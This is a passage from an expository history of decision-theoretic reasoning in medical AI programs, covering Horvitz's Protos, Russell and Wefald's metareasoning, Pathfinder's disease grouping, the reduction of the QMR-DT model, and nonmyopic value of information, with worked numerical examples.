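A doctor whose treatment threshold is 0.25 can stop after the third subproblem. Before each step, the program can calculate how much the range will narrow, since the width falls by exactly the weight of the subproblem it solves, but not where in the old range the new one will lie.

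The method's speed depends on how unequal the weights are. In the worst case they are all equal, and solving half of the subproblems only halves the range. The range tends to narrow faster in real networks, because some combinations of values are much more likely than others. Suppose 14 independent yes-or-no variables each take one of their two values with probability 0.8. Of the 16,384 subproblems, solving the 182 with the largest weights narrows the range to 0.5, and solving about 3,300, or 20 percent, narrows it to 0.05.

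When a new finding arrives, the program multiplies each weight by the probability of that finding under the subproblem's assumptions, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This works only if the program has finished processing the previous finding. Otherwise it has to put bounds on the weights too, which widens the final range. In a test with four findings in quick succession, the narrowest range the program could reach grew with each finding. One remedy is to calculate weights beforehand for the findings that matter most in emergencies.

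### How Protos chooses when to act

Horvitz's main example is a 79-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is going into respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once. If she isn't, the ventilator exposes her to needless risks, including pneumonia and a long hospital stay. An expert physician might assign these utilities:

| | Respiratory failure | No failure |
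|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Do not ventilate | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A utility of 0.40 means that the patient would accept a gamble with a 60 percent chance of immediate, painless death and a 40 percent chance of going on as if the emergency had never happened. This scale comes from Ronald Howard's work on decisions about risks to life. Howard's unit, the *micromort*, is a one-in-a-million chance of death, and Horvitz found it useful to ask an intensive-care physician how many micromorts each second of waiting adds.

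The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of failure is above 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 0.46. But a patient in failure may go into cardiac arrest while the program calculates, so the value of treatment falls from 0.40 toward 0.05. Once it has reached 0.20, the threshold is 0.67, so failure must be more probable for treatment to be worth the risk.

Protos estimates the EVC of solving one more subproblem as follows. Suppose the bounds on the probability of failure are 0.20 and 0.80. The program treats every value between them as equally likely, so an immediate decision depends on the midpoint, 0.50. There, ventilating has an expected utility of 0.55 and not ventilating has 0.525. The next subproblem has a weight of 0.30, so solving it will narrow the range from 0.60 to 0.30 and leave the new midpoint somewhere between 0.35 and 0.65. Protos treats these midpoints as equally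 likely too, and averages the expected utility of the best action over them:

EVC = 1 / (b − a) · ∫ max EU(A | m, later) dm − max EU(A | m₀, now).

The integral runs over the new midpoint m from a = 0.35 to b = 0.65, m₀ is the current midpoint, and each maximum is over the actions. If delay did no harm, the average would be 0.5635. The gain of 0.0135 comes from midpoints below 0.46, where the program would instead recommend not ventilating.

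Now suppose the value of ventilating a patient in failure drops from 0.40 to 0.39 while the program solves the subproblem. The EVC is then 0.010, and Protos keeps computing. If the value drops to 0.35, the EVC is −0.0025, and Protos recommends the ventilator immediately, although the true probability could still be on either side of the threshold.

The integral's exact solution is a short formula that takes very little time to evaluate. Horvitz acknowledges that its assumptions are not quite consistent. If the new range may lie anywhere in the old one, and the true probability anywhere in the new range, the true probability is more likely to be near the middle of the old range than near its ends. But the program starts by treating every value in the old range as equally likely. The inconsistency is small when a step narrows the range only slightly, and largest when a step halves it, as in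 this example.

A myopic rule can also stop too soon, because solving one subproblem may not change the decision even when solving two would. When the EVC of the next subproblem isn't positive, Protos checks the value of solving two, three or more, up to a fixed limit. If any of these values is positive, it solves one subproblem and starts the check again.

Updating all the weights after a new finding also takes time, so Protos first makes a rougher estimate based on how quickly the range narrowed in earlier cases. If this estimate isn't positive, the program recommends an action immediately.

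### Nine medical decisions

Horvitz tested Protos on three belief networks for intensive-care medicine. For each network, he chose findings that two diseases could explain and set utilities for treating each disease. He then compared three rules for when to act. The first is to finish the exact calculation before acting. The second is to act as soon as both bounds are on the same side of the treatment threshold, which doesn't require calculating the EVC. The third, which Protos uses, is to act once the EVC is no longer positive, even if the threshold still lies between the bounds.

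He scored each rule by the expected utility of its action at the time it acted, using the exact probability. The difference between two scores is the *value of metareasoning*, where metareasoning means reasoning about how, and how long, to reason about a problem. Each network has three cases, listed here in the same order in both columns of results:

| Network | Variables | Subproblems | Possible diseases | Protos's gain over finishing | Protos's gain over the threshold rule |
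|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | 37 | 108 | Heart failure or low blood volume | 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0, 0.01, 0 |
| VentPlan | 31 | 24 | Heart failure or pneumonia | 0.06, 0.05, 0 | 0.04, 0, 0 |
| DxNet | 81 | 54 | Embolism or pneumonia | 0.51, 0.05, 0.16 | 0, 0.04, 0 |

Protos did better than the finished calculation in eight of the nine cases, with a median gain of 0.05. In the remaining case, the probability was so close to the threshold that all the rules scored 0.25. But most of the benefit didn't depend on the EVC. Protos stopped at the same point as the threshold rule in six cases, and the threshold rule alone would have achieved about nine-tenths of the total gain across all nine.

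The second ALARM case shows a benefit and a weakness of the EVC. The patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. Low blood volume calls for extra fluids, but heart failure calls for drugs that remove fluid, so the wrong treatment could kill the patient. Protos stopped after 89 seconds, having solved 11 of the 108 subproblems, and recommended treatment for low blood volume. Its choice scored 0.21, compared with 0.18 for finishing the calculation, because finishing would have delayed treatment further. An instant exact calculation would have favored treatment for heart failure and scored 0.23. The EVC became positive again at 120 seconds, but that was too far ahead for Protos's limited search to find.

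The last DxNet case is a patient who has either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. These are the utilities at the start:

| | Embolism | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for embolism | 0.25, falling 2.5% per second | 0.55 |
| Treat for pneumonia | 0.02 | 1.00, falling 0.9% per second |

The value of the correct treatment falls over time until it equals the value of the wrong one. At first, treating for pneumonia is better unless the probability of embolism is above 0.66. Protos stopped when its upper bound on that probability fell below the threshold, and it recommended treating for pneumonia, as an instant exact calculation would have. After about 66 seconds, however, the correct treatment for pneumonia is worth only 0.55, no more than the wrong one, while treating for embolism still helps a patient who has one. By the time the exact calculation finishes,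 treating for embolism has become the better choice. Stopping early was worth 0.16 more than waiting for the exact calculation. When the value of embolism treatment fell by 2.0 percent per second instead of 2.5, the gain was only 0.05.

That sensitivity matters because Horvitz made up the utilities, with an emergency physician's help, to illustrate the method. He says he exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay because his networks were too simple to need the method at realistic speeds. The largest gain, 0.51 in the last case, is mostly a result of this exaggeration. The value of treating pneumonia correctly falls there by 0.8 percent per second, from 1.00 to as little as 0.35, so almost any rule that stops early will do much better than one that finishes.

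The comparison also depends on how slow the exact calculation is. Horvitz's runs bounded conditioning to the end, which takes about eight seconds per subproblem on ALARM. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter had published another exact method in 1988. Where such a method is faster, stopping early saves less time and so gains less.

Nine chosen cases show that stopping early can be better than finishing, and that a program can find a good stopping point without knowing the exact answer. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how much it is worth on average. Horvitz defined a measure for this, the value of metareasoning over a population of problems, but didn't calculate it. That would require knowing how often each kind of case occurs and how quickly real patients get worse.

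### Russell and Wefald's parallel theory

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory in the same years, mainly for programs that search through possible moves, as in chess. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe the theory's central idea as choosing at every moment either to deliberate or to act, whichever has the higher expected value.

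Suppose a chess program rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.50. Looking further ahead from B has a 20 percent chance of raising B's rating to 0.75 and otherwise lowers it to about 0.44. The program would switch to B only in the first case, for a gain of 0.15, so the extra search is worth 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, before subtracting anything for the time it takes. Looking further ahead from A might change A's rating to 0.68 or 0.52, but this search is worth nothing because the program would play A either way.

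Protos can determine the effect of its next step from the subproblem's weight, but a chess program has no such weights and must estimate how much a rating is likely to change. Russell and Subramanian credit Russell and Wefald with a general way to do part of this work in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how a single step will affect its choice.

Both theories can undervalue computation when applied to one step at a time. If the opponent has two equally strong replies to move B, finding a flaw in only one leaves B's rating unchanged, because the rating depends on the opponent's best reply. Examining either reply alone therefore appears worthless, and the program plays A, even if examining both would have shown that B wins.

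Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean worked on agents with several problems to solve at once. They assumed that the agent knows how the quality of each solution improves with the time spent on it, and looked for the schedule with the highest total quality. Their agent plans how to divide the available time among the problems, while Russell and Wefald's decides what to do next after every step.

### Who decides how long to decide?

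Deciding when to stop takes time too. Consider the flexible method from the first example, with a loss of 0.01 per second. A program that always stops after ten seconds gets 0.53 without any analysis. The best stopping time yields 0.67, so calculating it is worthwhile only if the calculation takes less than about 14 seconds. But predicting how long the calculation will take requires another estimate, which also takes time, and so on.

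Horvitz replies that the objection depends on each level of reasoning being as hard as the one below it. In Protos the higher level is easier, because evaluating a formula is much faster than solving a subproblem. If each check takes 0.1 seconds and each subproblem takes eight, the checks take up about 1 percent of the time, and a further level that decided when to skip them could save no more than that. Such a program isn't perfectly optimal, but skipping checks would improve it too little to justify another level. Horvitz adds that every program without a higher level already has a policy for what that level would decide. Protos's builder judged beforehand that its checks would be worth the time they take.

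This reply covers only checks that take little computing. A more accurate estimate of the expected value of computation (EVC) might look many steps ahead and take as long as the calculation it controls. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990) and a companion paper, Horvitz and Breese studied how to divide time between planning a calculation and carrying it out. One application is the search for a good set of variables to break a network's loops. Each combination of the variables' values gives a subproblem, so ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 subproblems and nine give 512. If each subproblem takes a second and the program needs an exact answer, it saves time by finding the smaller set in less than 512 seconds. When the outcome of the search is uncertain, the program should keep searching only while another second is expected to save more than a second of later work. If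 it needs only rough bounds, the search is worth less, because the program would have solved only the subproblems with the largest weights.

How to divide a program's time remained an open question. *Intelligent Real-Time Problem-Solving* (Rosenschein 1990), a report for the US Air Force to which Horvitz contributed, lists among its research goals ways to limit the time programs spend reasoning about their own reasoning. It also recommends looking for classes of control problems that, like Protos's, can be solved with a quick formula.

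Russell and Subramanian, by contrast, argue that the trouble lies in trying to find the best deliberation for each decision. I. J. Good's type II rationality, as they read it, requires a chess program to carry out the sequence of steps that leads to the best move in the time available. Finding that sequence may be harder than choosing the move. For chess, Good himself proposed a simple rule that sometimes picks a worse sequence. The rule is justified because it works well over many moves, but an agent that considers only the present move can't use that as a reason.

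They therefore compare programs instead of deliberations. Given a machine M and an environment E, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the value of everything the program does in that environment. A program with this property is *bounded-optimal*. It may reason about its own reasoning, follow stored rules or do both. Whatever it does, the designer has already counted the time it takes, so the program doesn't have to justify each check while it runs.

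Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with an automated mail sorter. In a simplified version, suppose a quick address reader takes 0.3 seconds and is right 80 percent of the time, while a slow one takes 0.6 seconds and is right 95 percent of the time. Half the letters reach the sorting gate after 0.5 seconds and half after one second. A program that uses only the quick reader sorts 80 percent of the letters correctly. One that uses only the slow reader sorts 47.5 percent correctly, because it finishes too late for half of them. One that runs the quick reader and then the slow one takes 0.9 seconds and sorts 87.5 percent correctly. The designer makes this comparison once, and the machine then sorts every letter without computing how long to spend on it.

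Finding the best program is usually much harder than this, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. They construct programs that have the property whatever the time pressure, and propose using them as parts of larger systems.

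Their approach ends the regress for the machine by giving the work to its designer, whose time is also limited. This is worthwhile if the machine will face many similar problems, but the designer must know what those problems will be. If most letters began to reach the gate after 0.2 seconds, neither reader would finish in time, and the program that was best in the old environment would sort few of them correctly.

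The nine medical cases show how much the choice of program can depend on the environment. If the cases were equally common, a program using the EVC would average only 0.01 more than one using the threshold rule, and a slightly slower EVC calculation could make the threshold rule the better choice. The EVC would be worth more in an environment where the bounds often stayed on both sides of the threshold while patients got worse.

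In *Models of Continual Computation* (1997), Horvitz asked how a machine should use its idle time to prepare for problems it may face next. A second of work on a possible problem saves a second later only if that problem arises, so the expected saving, in seconds, equals the problem's probability. If a delay is equally harmful for every problem, the machine should start with the most likely one.

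Suppose three problems have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each takes ten seconds to solve. Without preparation, the expected delay is nine seconds. With 15 idle seconds, the machine can solve the most likely problem and half of the next, which reduces the expected delay to 2.5 seconds. In 1998 Horvitz applied the same approach to fetching content over slow network connections before a user asks for it.

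## 1989 to 1990: simplifying large medical models

Protos saved computing time. In his 1987 paper, Horvitz had also warned that a doctor might be unable to follow a program's reasoning. He encountered this problem with Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists identify lymph-node diseases from tissue under a microscope. He grouped diseases so that the doctor had fewer things to think about at once. In 1990 he and David Heckerman also proposed a way to shrink a far larger model of internal medicine by leaving out whatever was unlikely to affect a particular patient's treatment.

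### How Pathfinder works

Heckerman, Horvitz and Larry Fagan at Stanford began the Pathfinder project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. Lymph nodes are among the hardest tissues to diagnose. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65 percent of the time. Pathfinder covers about 60 diseases, roughly half of them malignant, and up to 120 features of the tissue. Each feature has two to ten possible values. Necrosis (dead tissue), for example, may be absent, present or prominent.

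The pathologist enters a few striking features, and Pathfinder calculates the probability of every disease. If she asks what to look for next, Pathfinder makes a myopic estimate of the expected value of information (EVI) for each feature she hasn't reported, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. She enters what she sees, and Pathfinder updates the probabilities. This repeats until only one disease is left or no further observation is worth its cost.

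In one consultation, the pathologist reports three features of the follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells. One is that they fill more than 90 percent of the tissue. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, a kind of white blood cell. She finds that they are prominent, which leaves an early phase of AIDS as the only possible diagnosis.

To calculate the value of an observation, Pathfinder needs a utility for each pairing of a true disease with a diagnosis. Nathwani supplied these by imagining himself as the patient. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often fatal, while mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few weeks of needless antibiotics. Pathfinder also offers a simpler scale, which gives 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for any other. This scale suits students, and researchers who want to tell subtypes apart even when the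 treatment is the same.

### Six diseases in two groups

Early versions of Pathfinder always reasoned about individual diseases. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989), in *Update on the Pathfinder Project*, report that users found the resulting behavior confusing. The pathologists tended to think about groups of similar diseases and preferred to finish one part of the problem before moving to another.

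A small example shows how a sensible calculation can produce a strange question. Suppose six diseases are possible. H₁, H₃ and H₅ are benign, and H₂, H₄ and H₆ are malignant. The pathologist can look for feature X or feature Y:

| | H₁ | H₃ | H₅ | H₂ | H₄ | H₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of seeing X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
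| Chance of seeing Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the simple scale, expected utility is the chance of naming the right disease. Without another observation, the best guess is H₁, which is right 30 percent of the time. Looking for X raises this chance to 43 percent and looking for Y raises it to 50 percent, so the program recommends Y. But Y gives no information about whether the patient has cancer, which a pathologist may want to know first.

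Now put the benign diseases in group G₁ and the malignant ones in G₂. Because the patient has exactly one of the six diseases, the probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities:

P(G) = Σ P(H), summed over the diseases H in G.

This gives 0.60 for G₁ and 0.40 for G₂. The same sum gives the group probabilities after any observation. The program then calculates the EVI as before, with groups in place of diseases and a utility of 1 for naming the right group:

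| | Chance of naming the right disease | Chance of naming the right group |
|---|---|---|
| No further observation | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After looking for X | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| After looking for Y | 0.50 | 0.60 |

X is now worth 0.26 and Y is worth 0. Y separates H₁ from the other benign diseases, but it appears half the time in each group, so seeing it leaves the group probabilities at 0.60 and 0.40. Any test that distinguishes only among members of one group has no value in a grouped analysis.

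Whether a test helps distinguish the benign and malignant groups can change during a case. If new evidence raised H₁'s share of the benign group from one-half to three-quarters, Y would appear in 75 percent of benign cases and still in 50 percent of malignant ones, so it would provide some information about the groups. Pathfinder therefore keeps the probabilities of all the individual diseases and adds them up again after each observation.

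The scores of 1 and 0 don't measure how much harm a mistake does. An analysis that reflects the patient's interests needs a separate utility for each pair of groups, but nobody can ask for these in advance if the doctor makes up groups as she goes. Horvitz suggested using the average or the lowest of the utilities for the individual diseases.

These shortcuts can lead to different decisions. Suppose correct treatment is worth 1 and treating a benign disease as malignant is worth 0.8. Treating a malignant disease as benign is worth 0.9 for a slow lymphoma and 0.3 for an aggressive one. With the average of these two values, 0.6, the disease should be treated as malignant if the probability of malignancy is above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. With the lowest value, the threshold is 0.22. If the probability is 0.28, using the average leads to treatment for a benign disease, and using the lowest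 value leads to treatment for a malignant one. The better choice depends on which lymphoma is more likely, and neither shortcut takes that into account.

### Groups that doctors already used

Horvitz took the groups from doctors because he wanted them to understand the program's advice. In 1993 he published a method for forming groups automatically from utilities, but a program that uses it also has to explain any group that doctors don't recognize.

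He drew partly on psychology. George Miller had argued in 1956 that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and another study had put the number at two when there are distractions. Studies had also found that medical specialists often manage complicated cases by grouping the possibilities. Pathologists on the project did the same. In one common scheme, a pathologist first asks whether a disease is benign or malignant. If it is malignant, she asks whether it began in the lymph system or spread from elsewhere. If it began in the lymph system, she asks whether it is Hodgkin's or non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and only then compares individual diseases. She has only a few alternatives to consider at each stage.

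Other pathologists grouped diseases differently. The project's chief expert classified them by the type of cell that was multiplying. A trainee he considered especially gifted started from the overall pattern of the tissue, such as whether the node's normal architecture was intact. In *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy* (1986), Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues had already tried to make Pathfinder's questions easier to justify by having the system follow a hierarchy of this kind. In *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* (1989), they introduced a version that let users choose among several hierarchies or define their own groups.

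Each grouping has its own window, and when the user clicks on a window, the program recommends observations for that grouping. Some groupings are based on the current probabilities instead of medical categories. In one case, the leading disease had a probability of 0.473 and the other eight together had 0.527. If a pathologist selected this grouping, the program would recommend observations that help to confirm or rule out the leading disease.

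### Shorter explanations

In another case, Pathfinder's full list contained 62 diseases. The most probable were florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition, at 0.22 and a lymphoma at 0.17. After grouping, the pathologist saw a probability of 0.60 for benign diseases, 0.38 for lymphomas and 0.01 for cancers from elsewhere. The individual diseases were still listed under each heading.

Grouping diseases also shortened Pathfinder's explanations of its recommendations. For each possible value of a feature, Pathfinder drew a bar whose length, the weight of evidence, showed how strongly that value would favor one disease over another. There are 1,891 pairs to compare among 62 diseases but only three among three groups.

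A shorter explanation still depends on which question it answers. In the case above, Pathfinder recommended examining the medullary sinuses, channels inside the lymph node. Open sinuses would be evidence against florid follicular hyperplasia, but also evidence that the disease is benign.

These statements are consistent. Suppose the sinuses are open in 40 percent of patients with the leading disease, 70 percent of those with other benign diseases and 30 percent of those with malignant ones. If the probabilities of these three groups are 0.22, 0.38 and 0.40, the sinuses are open in 49 percent of patients who don't have the leading disease, so finding them open is slight evidence against that disease. But they are open in 59 percent of all benign cases and only 30 percent of malignant ones. A doctor worried about cancer should therefore find open sinuses reassuring, but might miss this by looking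 only at the leading disease.

Horvitz thought that clearer advice could help a doctor more even if the analysis behind it was less precise. Suppose a detailed analysis yields an expected utility of 0.90 when the doctor follows it, but she finds it so obscure that she follows it only 60 percent of the time. Otherwise she relies on her own judgment, which yields 0.70. Her average is 0.82. If a clearer, grouped analysis yields only 0.88 but she follows it 90 percent of the time, her average is 0.86.

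In Pathfinder, the user chose the level of detail. Horvitz left for future work a program that would weigh the loss of information against the gain in clarity. Such a program would need a good deal of information about its user. For example, he had found that pathologists differed in how much they disliked switching between low and high magnification.

### How much accuracy did grouping cost?

Horvitz wrote that grouping could make Pathfinder's reasoning more natural without significantly worsening its recommendations, but he gave no figure for the loss. The nearest evidence comes from an informal study that Heckerman and colleagues did to find out whether the program's questions depended on the individual patient's preferences. They compared the usual version with one that assigned a utility of 1 to any diagnosis that correctly classed the disease as benign or malignant, and 0 to any other.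 This is the same as a grouped analysis with two groups. The two versions often recommended similar observations.

The study is encouraging, but Heckerman and colleagues do not report how many cases they tried, how often the recommendations differed, or how much utility was lost when they did. They also found that the program's choice of diagnosis was more sensitive to the utilities than its choice of questions was, so they did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis.

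That restriction limits the harm grouping can do. In the six-disease example, a pathologist who looks for both features names the right disease 61 percent of the time, whichever she looks for first. Grouping affects the result if she stops after one feature. If she looks only for X, she names the right disease 43 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if she looks only for Y. But she is right about whether the disease is malignant 86 percent of the time with X, compared with 60 percent with Y.

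The project's formal evaluation, *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991), compared a version that treated all features as independent given the disease with one that represented their dependencies. A pathologist entered the features of 53 cases into both. The researchers used the expert's probabilities to calculate how much expected utility the patient would lose by receiving the program's best diagnosis instead of the expert's. In the 1989 update's results, the average loss was equivalent to a risk of death of 340 micromorts for the simpler version and 16 for the version with dependencies. At Nathwani's rate of $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient, although the losses varied widely from case to case. The version with dependencies took 85 hours to build, and the simpler one took 48.

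The same measure could have quantified any loss in diagnostic quality from grouping, by running each case with and without groups and comparing the final diagnoses. Testing whether doctors understood the grouped advice better would require a comparison between users.

One of the 53 cases shows that merging diseases can be harmful if the program also discards the distinction between them. Necrotizing lymphadenitis has two subtypes. One always produces necrosis and sometimes many plasma cells, a kind of immune cell. The other, Kikuchi's, may occur without necrosis but never produces many plasma cells. So a lymph node with many plasma cells and no necrosis can't have either subtype.

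Suppose the two subtypes are equally common. Many plasma cells appear in 40 percent of patients with the first subtype, necrosis is absent in 40 percent of patients with Kikuchi's, and neither finding occurs in the other subtype. In the merged disease, each finding has a probability of 0.20. A program that treats the findings as independent gives their combination a probability of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, although the two never occur together. The older version of Pathfinder made this kind of mistake because it had no subtypes. The later version avoids it by calculating with the individual diseases first, then adding up the probabilities of those in each group.

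### Cutting a general model down to one patient

Pathfinder can add up probabilities because two lymph-node diseases almost never occur in the same part of a node, but patients in general medicine often have several diseases at once. QMR-DT is a belief network for internal medicine. It came from Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic program whose knowledge base had taken more than 25 person-years to build. The network has 534 diseases, 4,040 symptoms and other findings, and 40,740 arrows between them. Each disease may be present or absent, so there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ combinations of diseases.

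QMR-DT calculated probabilities but didn't recommend treatments. In *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, presented in 1990, Heckerman and Horvitz explain why a list of likely diseases is not enough. A patient may have only a 1 percent chance of syphilis, so the program would probably not mention it. But penicillin has few side effects, and untreated syphilis is serious. If needless penicillin lowers utility by 0.001 and treating a patient who has syphilis raises it by 0.3, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of syphilis is above about 0.3 percent, as it is for this patient.

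They therefore proposed an influence diagram that adds treatments and the patient's utility to the network. To keep it manageable, they divided the utility into components, each depending on only a few diseases and treatments. One part of the diagram concerns two herpes infections of the cornea that both cause a red eye:

| Component of utility | Disease | Treatments that affect it |
|---|---|---|
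| u₁ | Herpes zoster | Acyclovir, prednisone |
| u₂ | Herpes simplex | Prednisone, which can do great harm |
| u₃ | Herpes simplex | Ara-A |

A doctor who considers prednisone for zoster also has to think about simplex, so the drug links the two infections. Three yes-or-no treatments give eight combinations to compare, and twenty linked treatments would give more than a million.

Before any patient arrives, the program calculates the treatment threshold for each pairing of a treatment with a disease it can treat, assuming that the patient has no other disease and receives no other treatment. These thresholds are the same for all patients, so the program calculates them only once.

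When a patient arrives, the program uses the whole network to calculate the probability of each disease given the findings. If few findings are present, an exact method is fast enough. Otherwise, the program calculates upper and lower bounds. It then rules out a treatment if, for every disease the treatment is meant for, the upper bound is below the threshold. Suppose the patient with the red eye has these figures:

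| Treatment | Intended for | Threshold | Upper bound on disease | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclovir | Zoster | 0.05 | 0.20 | Keep |
| Prednisone | Zoster | 0.30 | 0.20 | Rule out |
| Ara-A | Simplex | 0.10 | 0.25 | Keep |

Next, the program deletes each component of utility for which it has ruled out every relevant treatment. Here it deletes u₂, which depends on prednisone alone. It keeps u₁ because acyclovir also affects it. Finally, the program deletes every disease and treatment that no longer has a connection to the patient's utility, and solves the remaining model.

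With the small model, the program still has to decide whether to prescribe acyclovir and ara-A, but without prednisone it can decide on each separately. Heckerman and Horvitz expected most of the savings to come from breaking such links rather than from having fewer variables. In another example, the asthma drug theophylline interacts badly with a heart drug and with an antibiotic. Once the program rules out theophylline, it can consider treatments for the heart and the infection separately.

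Using the upper bound makes the method cautious. If the program has had time to establish only that the probability of zoster is below 0.35, it keeps prednisone. Heckerman and Horvitz justify this by arguing that dropping a useful treatment may harm the patient, while keeping a useless one wastes some computing. They acknowledge that the waste is small only if the extra treatment doesn't make the model much harder to solve, and that nobody had yet measured these effects.

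### When the small model gives the wrong answer

The method can still drop a treatment that the full model would recommend, because it compares each disease's probability with a threshold separately, while one drug may treat two diseases. Suppose a drug's side effects do a harm of 0.10, and the drug gives a benefit of 0.40 for each of two diseases that the patient has. The threshold for each disease is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the patient has a 24 percent chance of each, the program rules out the drug. But the drug's expected benefit is 0.24 × 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.192, so the patient misses an expected net benefit of 0.092.

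A similar error can occur with drugs that work only in combination, because each threshold is set for a patient who receives no other treatment. Lowering the thresholds could guard against both errors but would make the model larger.

Heckerman and Horvitz themselves gave the example of one drug for two diseases, and conjectured that such cases would be rare. They planned to test this after building a substantial part of the treatment model, so in 1990 they had neither an error rate nor a measurement of the time saved. The method also still requires a large computation, because the program has to calculate the disease probabilities from the full network before it can leave anything out.

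### Reducing a model or building one up

Earlier programs had worked in the opposite direction, starting with nothing and adding what a case seemed to require. The Present Illness Program, from the 1970s, helped doctors with patients who had various kinds of swelling. It stored a set of trigger findings for each disease. When one appeared, the program began to consider that disease, along with others that competed with it or often accompanied it. This kept the problem small, but the triggers weren't based on the value of the resulting decision. For example, a program that considers syphilis only after a strong sign of it can miss cases where the probability of syphilis is just 1 percent but penicillin is still worthwhile.

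Samuel Holtzman and John Breese had developed a more formal approach, in which an expert writes rules about small pieces of a problem and a program assembles them into an influence diagram. One rule might describe the interaction between theophylline and the heart drug. Heckerman and Horvitz objected that in a field as large as internal medicine, an expert would find it very hard to keep all the rules consistent, and that inconsistent rules may produce an invalid diagram. An expert who builds the whole diagram has to make its parts consistent from the start.

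Michael Wellman's method represents the direction of effects without using numbers. It can represent that theophylline may relieve asthma, but not how likely it is to do so or how much the patient would value the relief. At that level of detail, almost every variable in internal medicine might matter to almost every patient, so the method would leave out very little. Heckerman and Horvitz's method uses probabilities and thresholds, so it can discard a treatment that might conceivably help but probably isn't worth its side effects.

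Their method requires someone to build the comprehensive model first. Quick Medical Reference had already taken 25 person-years and covered diseases and findings, but treatments and utilities still had to be added for hundreds of diseases. This effort makes sense in medicine, where the same diseases recur across patients. Heckerman and Horvitz thought that assembling a model from rules might work better in fields such as stock trading, where unforeseeable situations are common and nobody can write down the whole problem in advance.

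## From 1991: choosing which observations to make

Pathfinder calculated the value of each observation as though the pathologist would make her diagnosis immediately after it, but she usually made several more observations first. In 1991 Heckerman, Horvitz and Blackford Middleton, a physician at Stanford, published a way to value many observations together. Later researchers worked out when choosing one observation at a time is nearly as good as choosing the best set.

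### Why programs look one test ahead

An ideal program would compare complete testing plans, each specifying which test to order first, what to order next after each possible result, and when to stop. Gorry (1967), in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how quickly the possibilities multiply. With ten yes-or-no tests, there are 20 combinations of a first test and its result, 5,760 combinations for three tests in a row, and 967,680 for five.

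Choosing a fixed set of tests in advance is also hard, since 20 tests can be combined into more than a million sets. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, presented in 2005, Andreas Krause and Carlos Guestrin of Carnegie Mellon University report that finding the most informative set is NP-hard even in networks where at most one path connects any two variables. A program can quickly calculate a probability in those networks, but working out how much uncertainty even a single set of observations would leave can be very slow.

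Most programs therefore followed the same myopic rule as Pathfinder, choosing the best single test after each result and stopping when none was worth its cost. Heckerman and colleagues point out in their 1991 paper, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, that this procedure contradicts its own assumption, because it evaluates each test as if no other would follow and then goes on to consider another.

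### Worthless alone, valuable together

Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. A person in another room guesses whether the light is on, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Switches she sees | Chance of a correct guess | Value of seeing them |
|---|---|---|
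| Neither | 0.5 | – |
| Either one alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |

She learns nothing from seeing one switch, because the other is still equally likely to match or differ. If 0.01 is deducted for each look, she makes neither look under the myopic rule and is left with 0.50, when she could have had 0.98 by looking at both.

Few medical tests are related in this way, but a more common failure occurs when each test is too weak to change the decision. The poor test in the chest-pain example is positive for 60 percent of ill patients and 50 percent of healthy ones. It is worth nothing because the doctor treats the patient whatever the result.

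Suppose the doctor can order two such tests whose errors are independent. Two negative results lower the probability of illness to 0.048 / 0.223, or about 0.215, which is below the treatment threshold of 0.25, so she withholds treatment. Withholding it spares 17.5 percent of all patients a needless treatment, for a gain of 0.175 × 0.3 = 0.0525. It also leaves 4.8 percent of all patients ill and untreated, for a loss of 0.048 × 0.9 = 0.0432. The pair is therefore worth about 0.009, although each test alone is worth 0.

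### How much does looking ahead matter?

Heckerman and colleagues knew of little research on this question. In one study, *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis*, Gorry and Barnett (1968) examined a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. According to Heckerman and colleagues, the study showed that looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce the program's accuracy.

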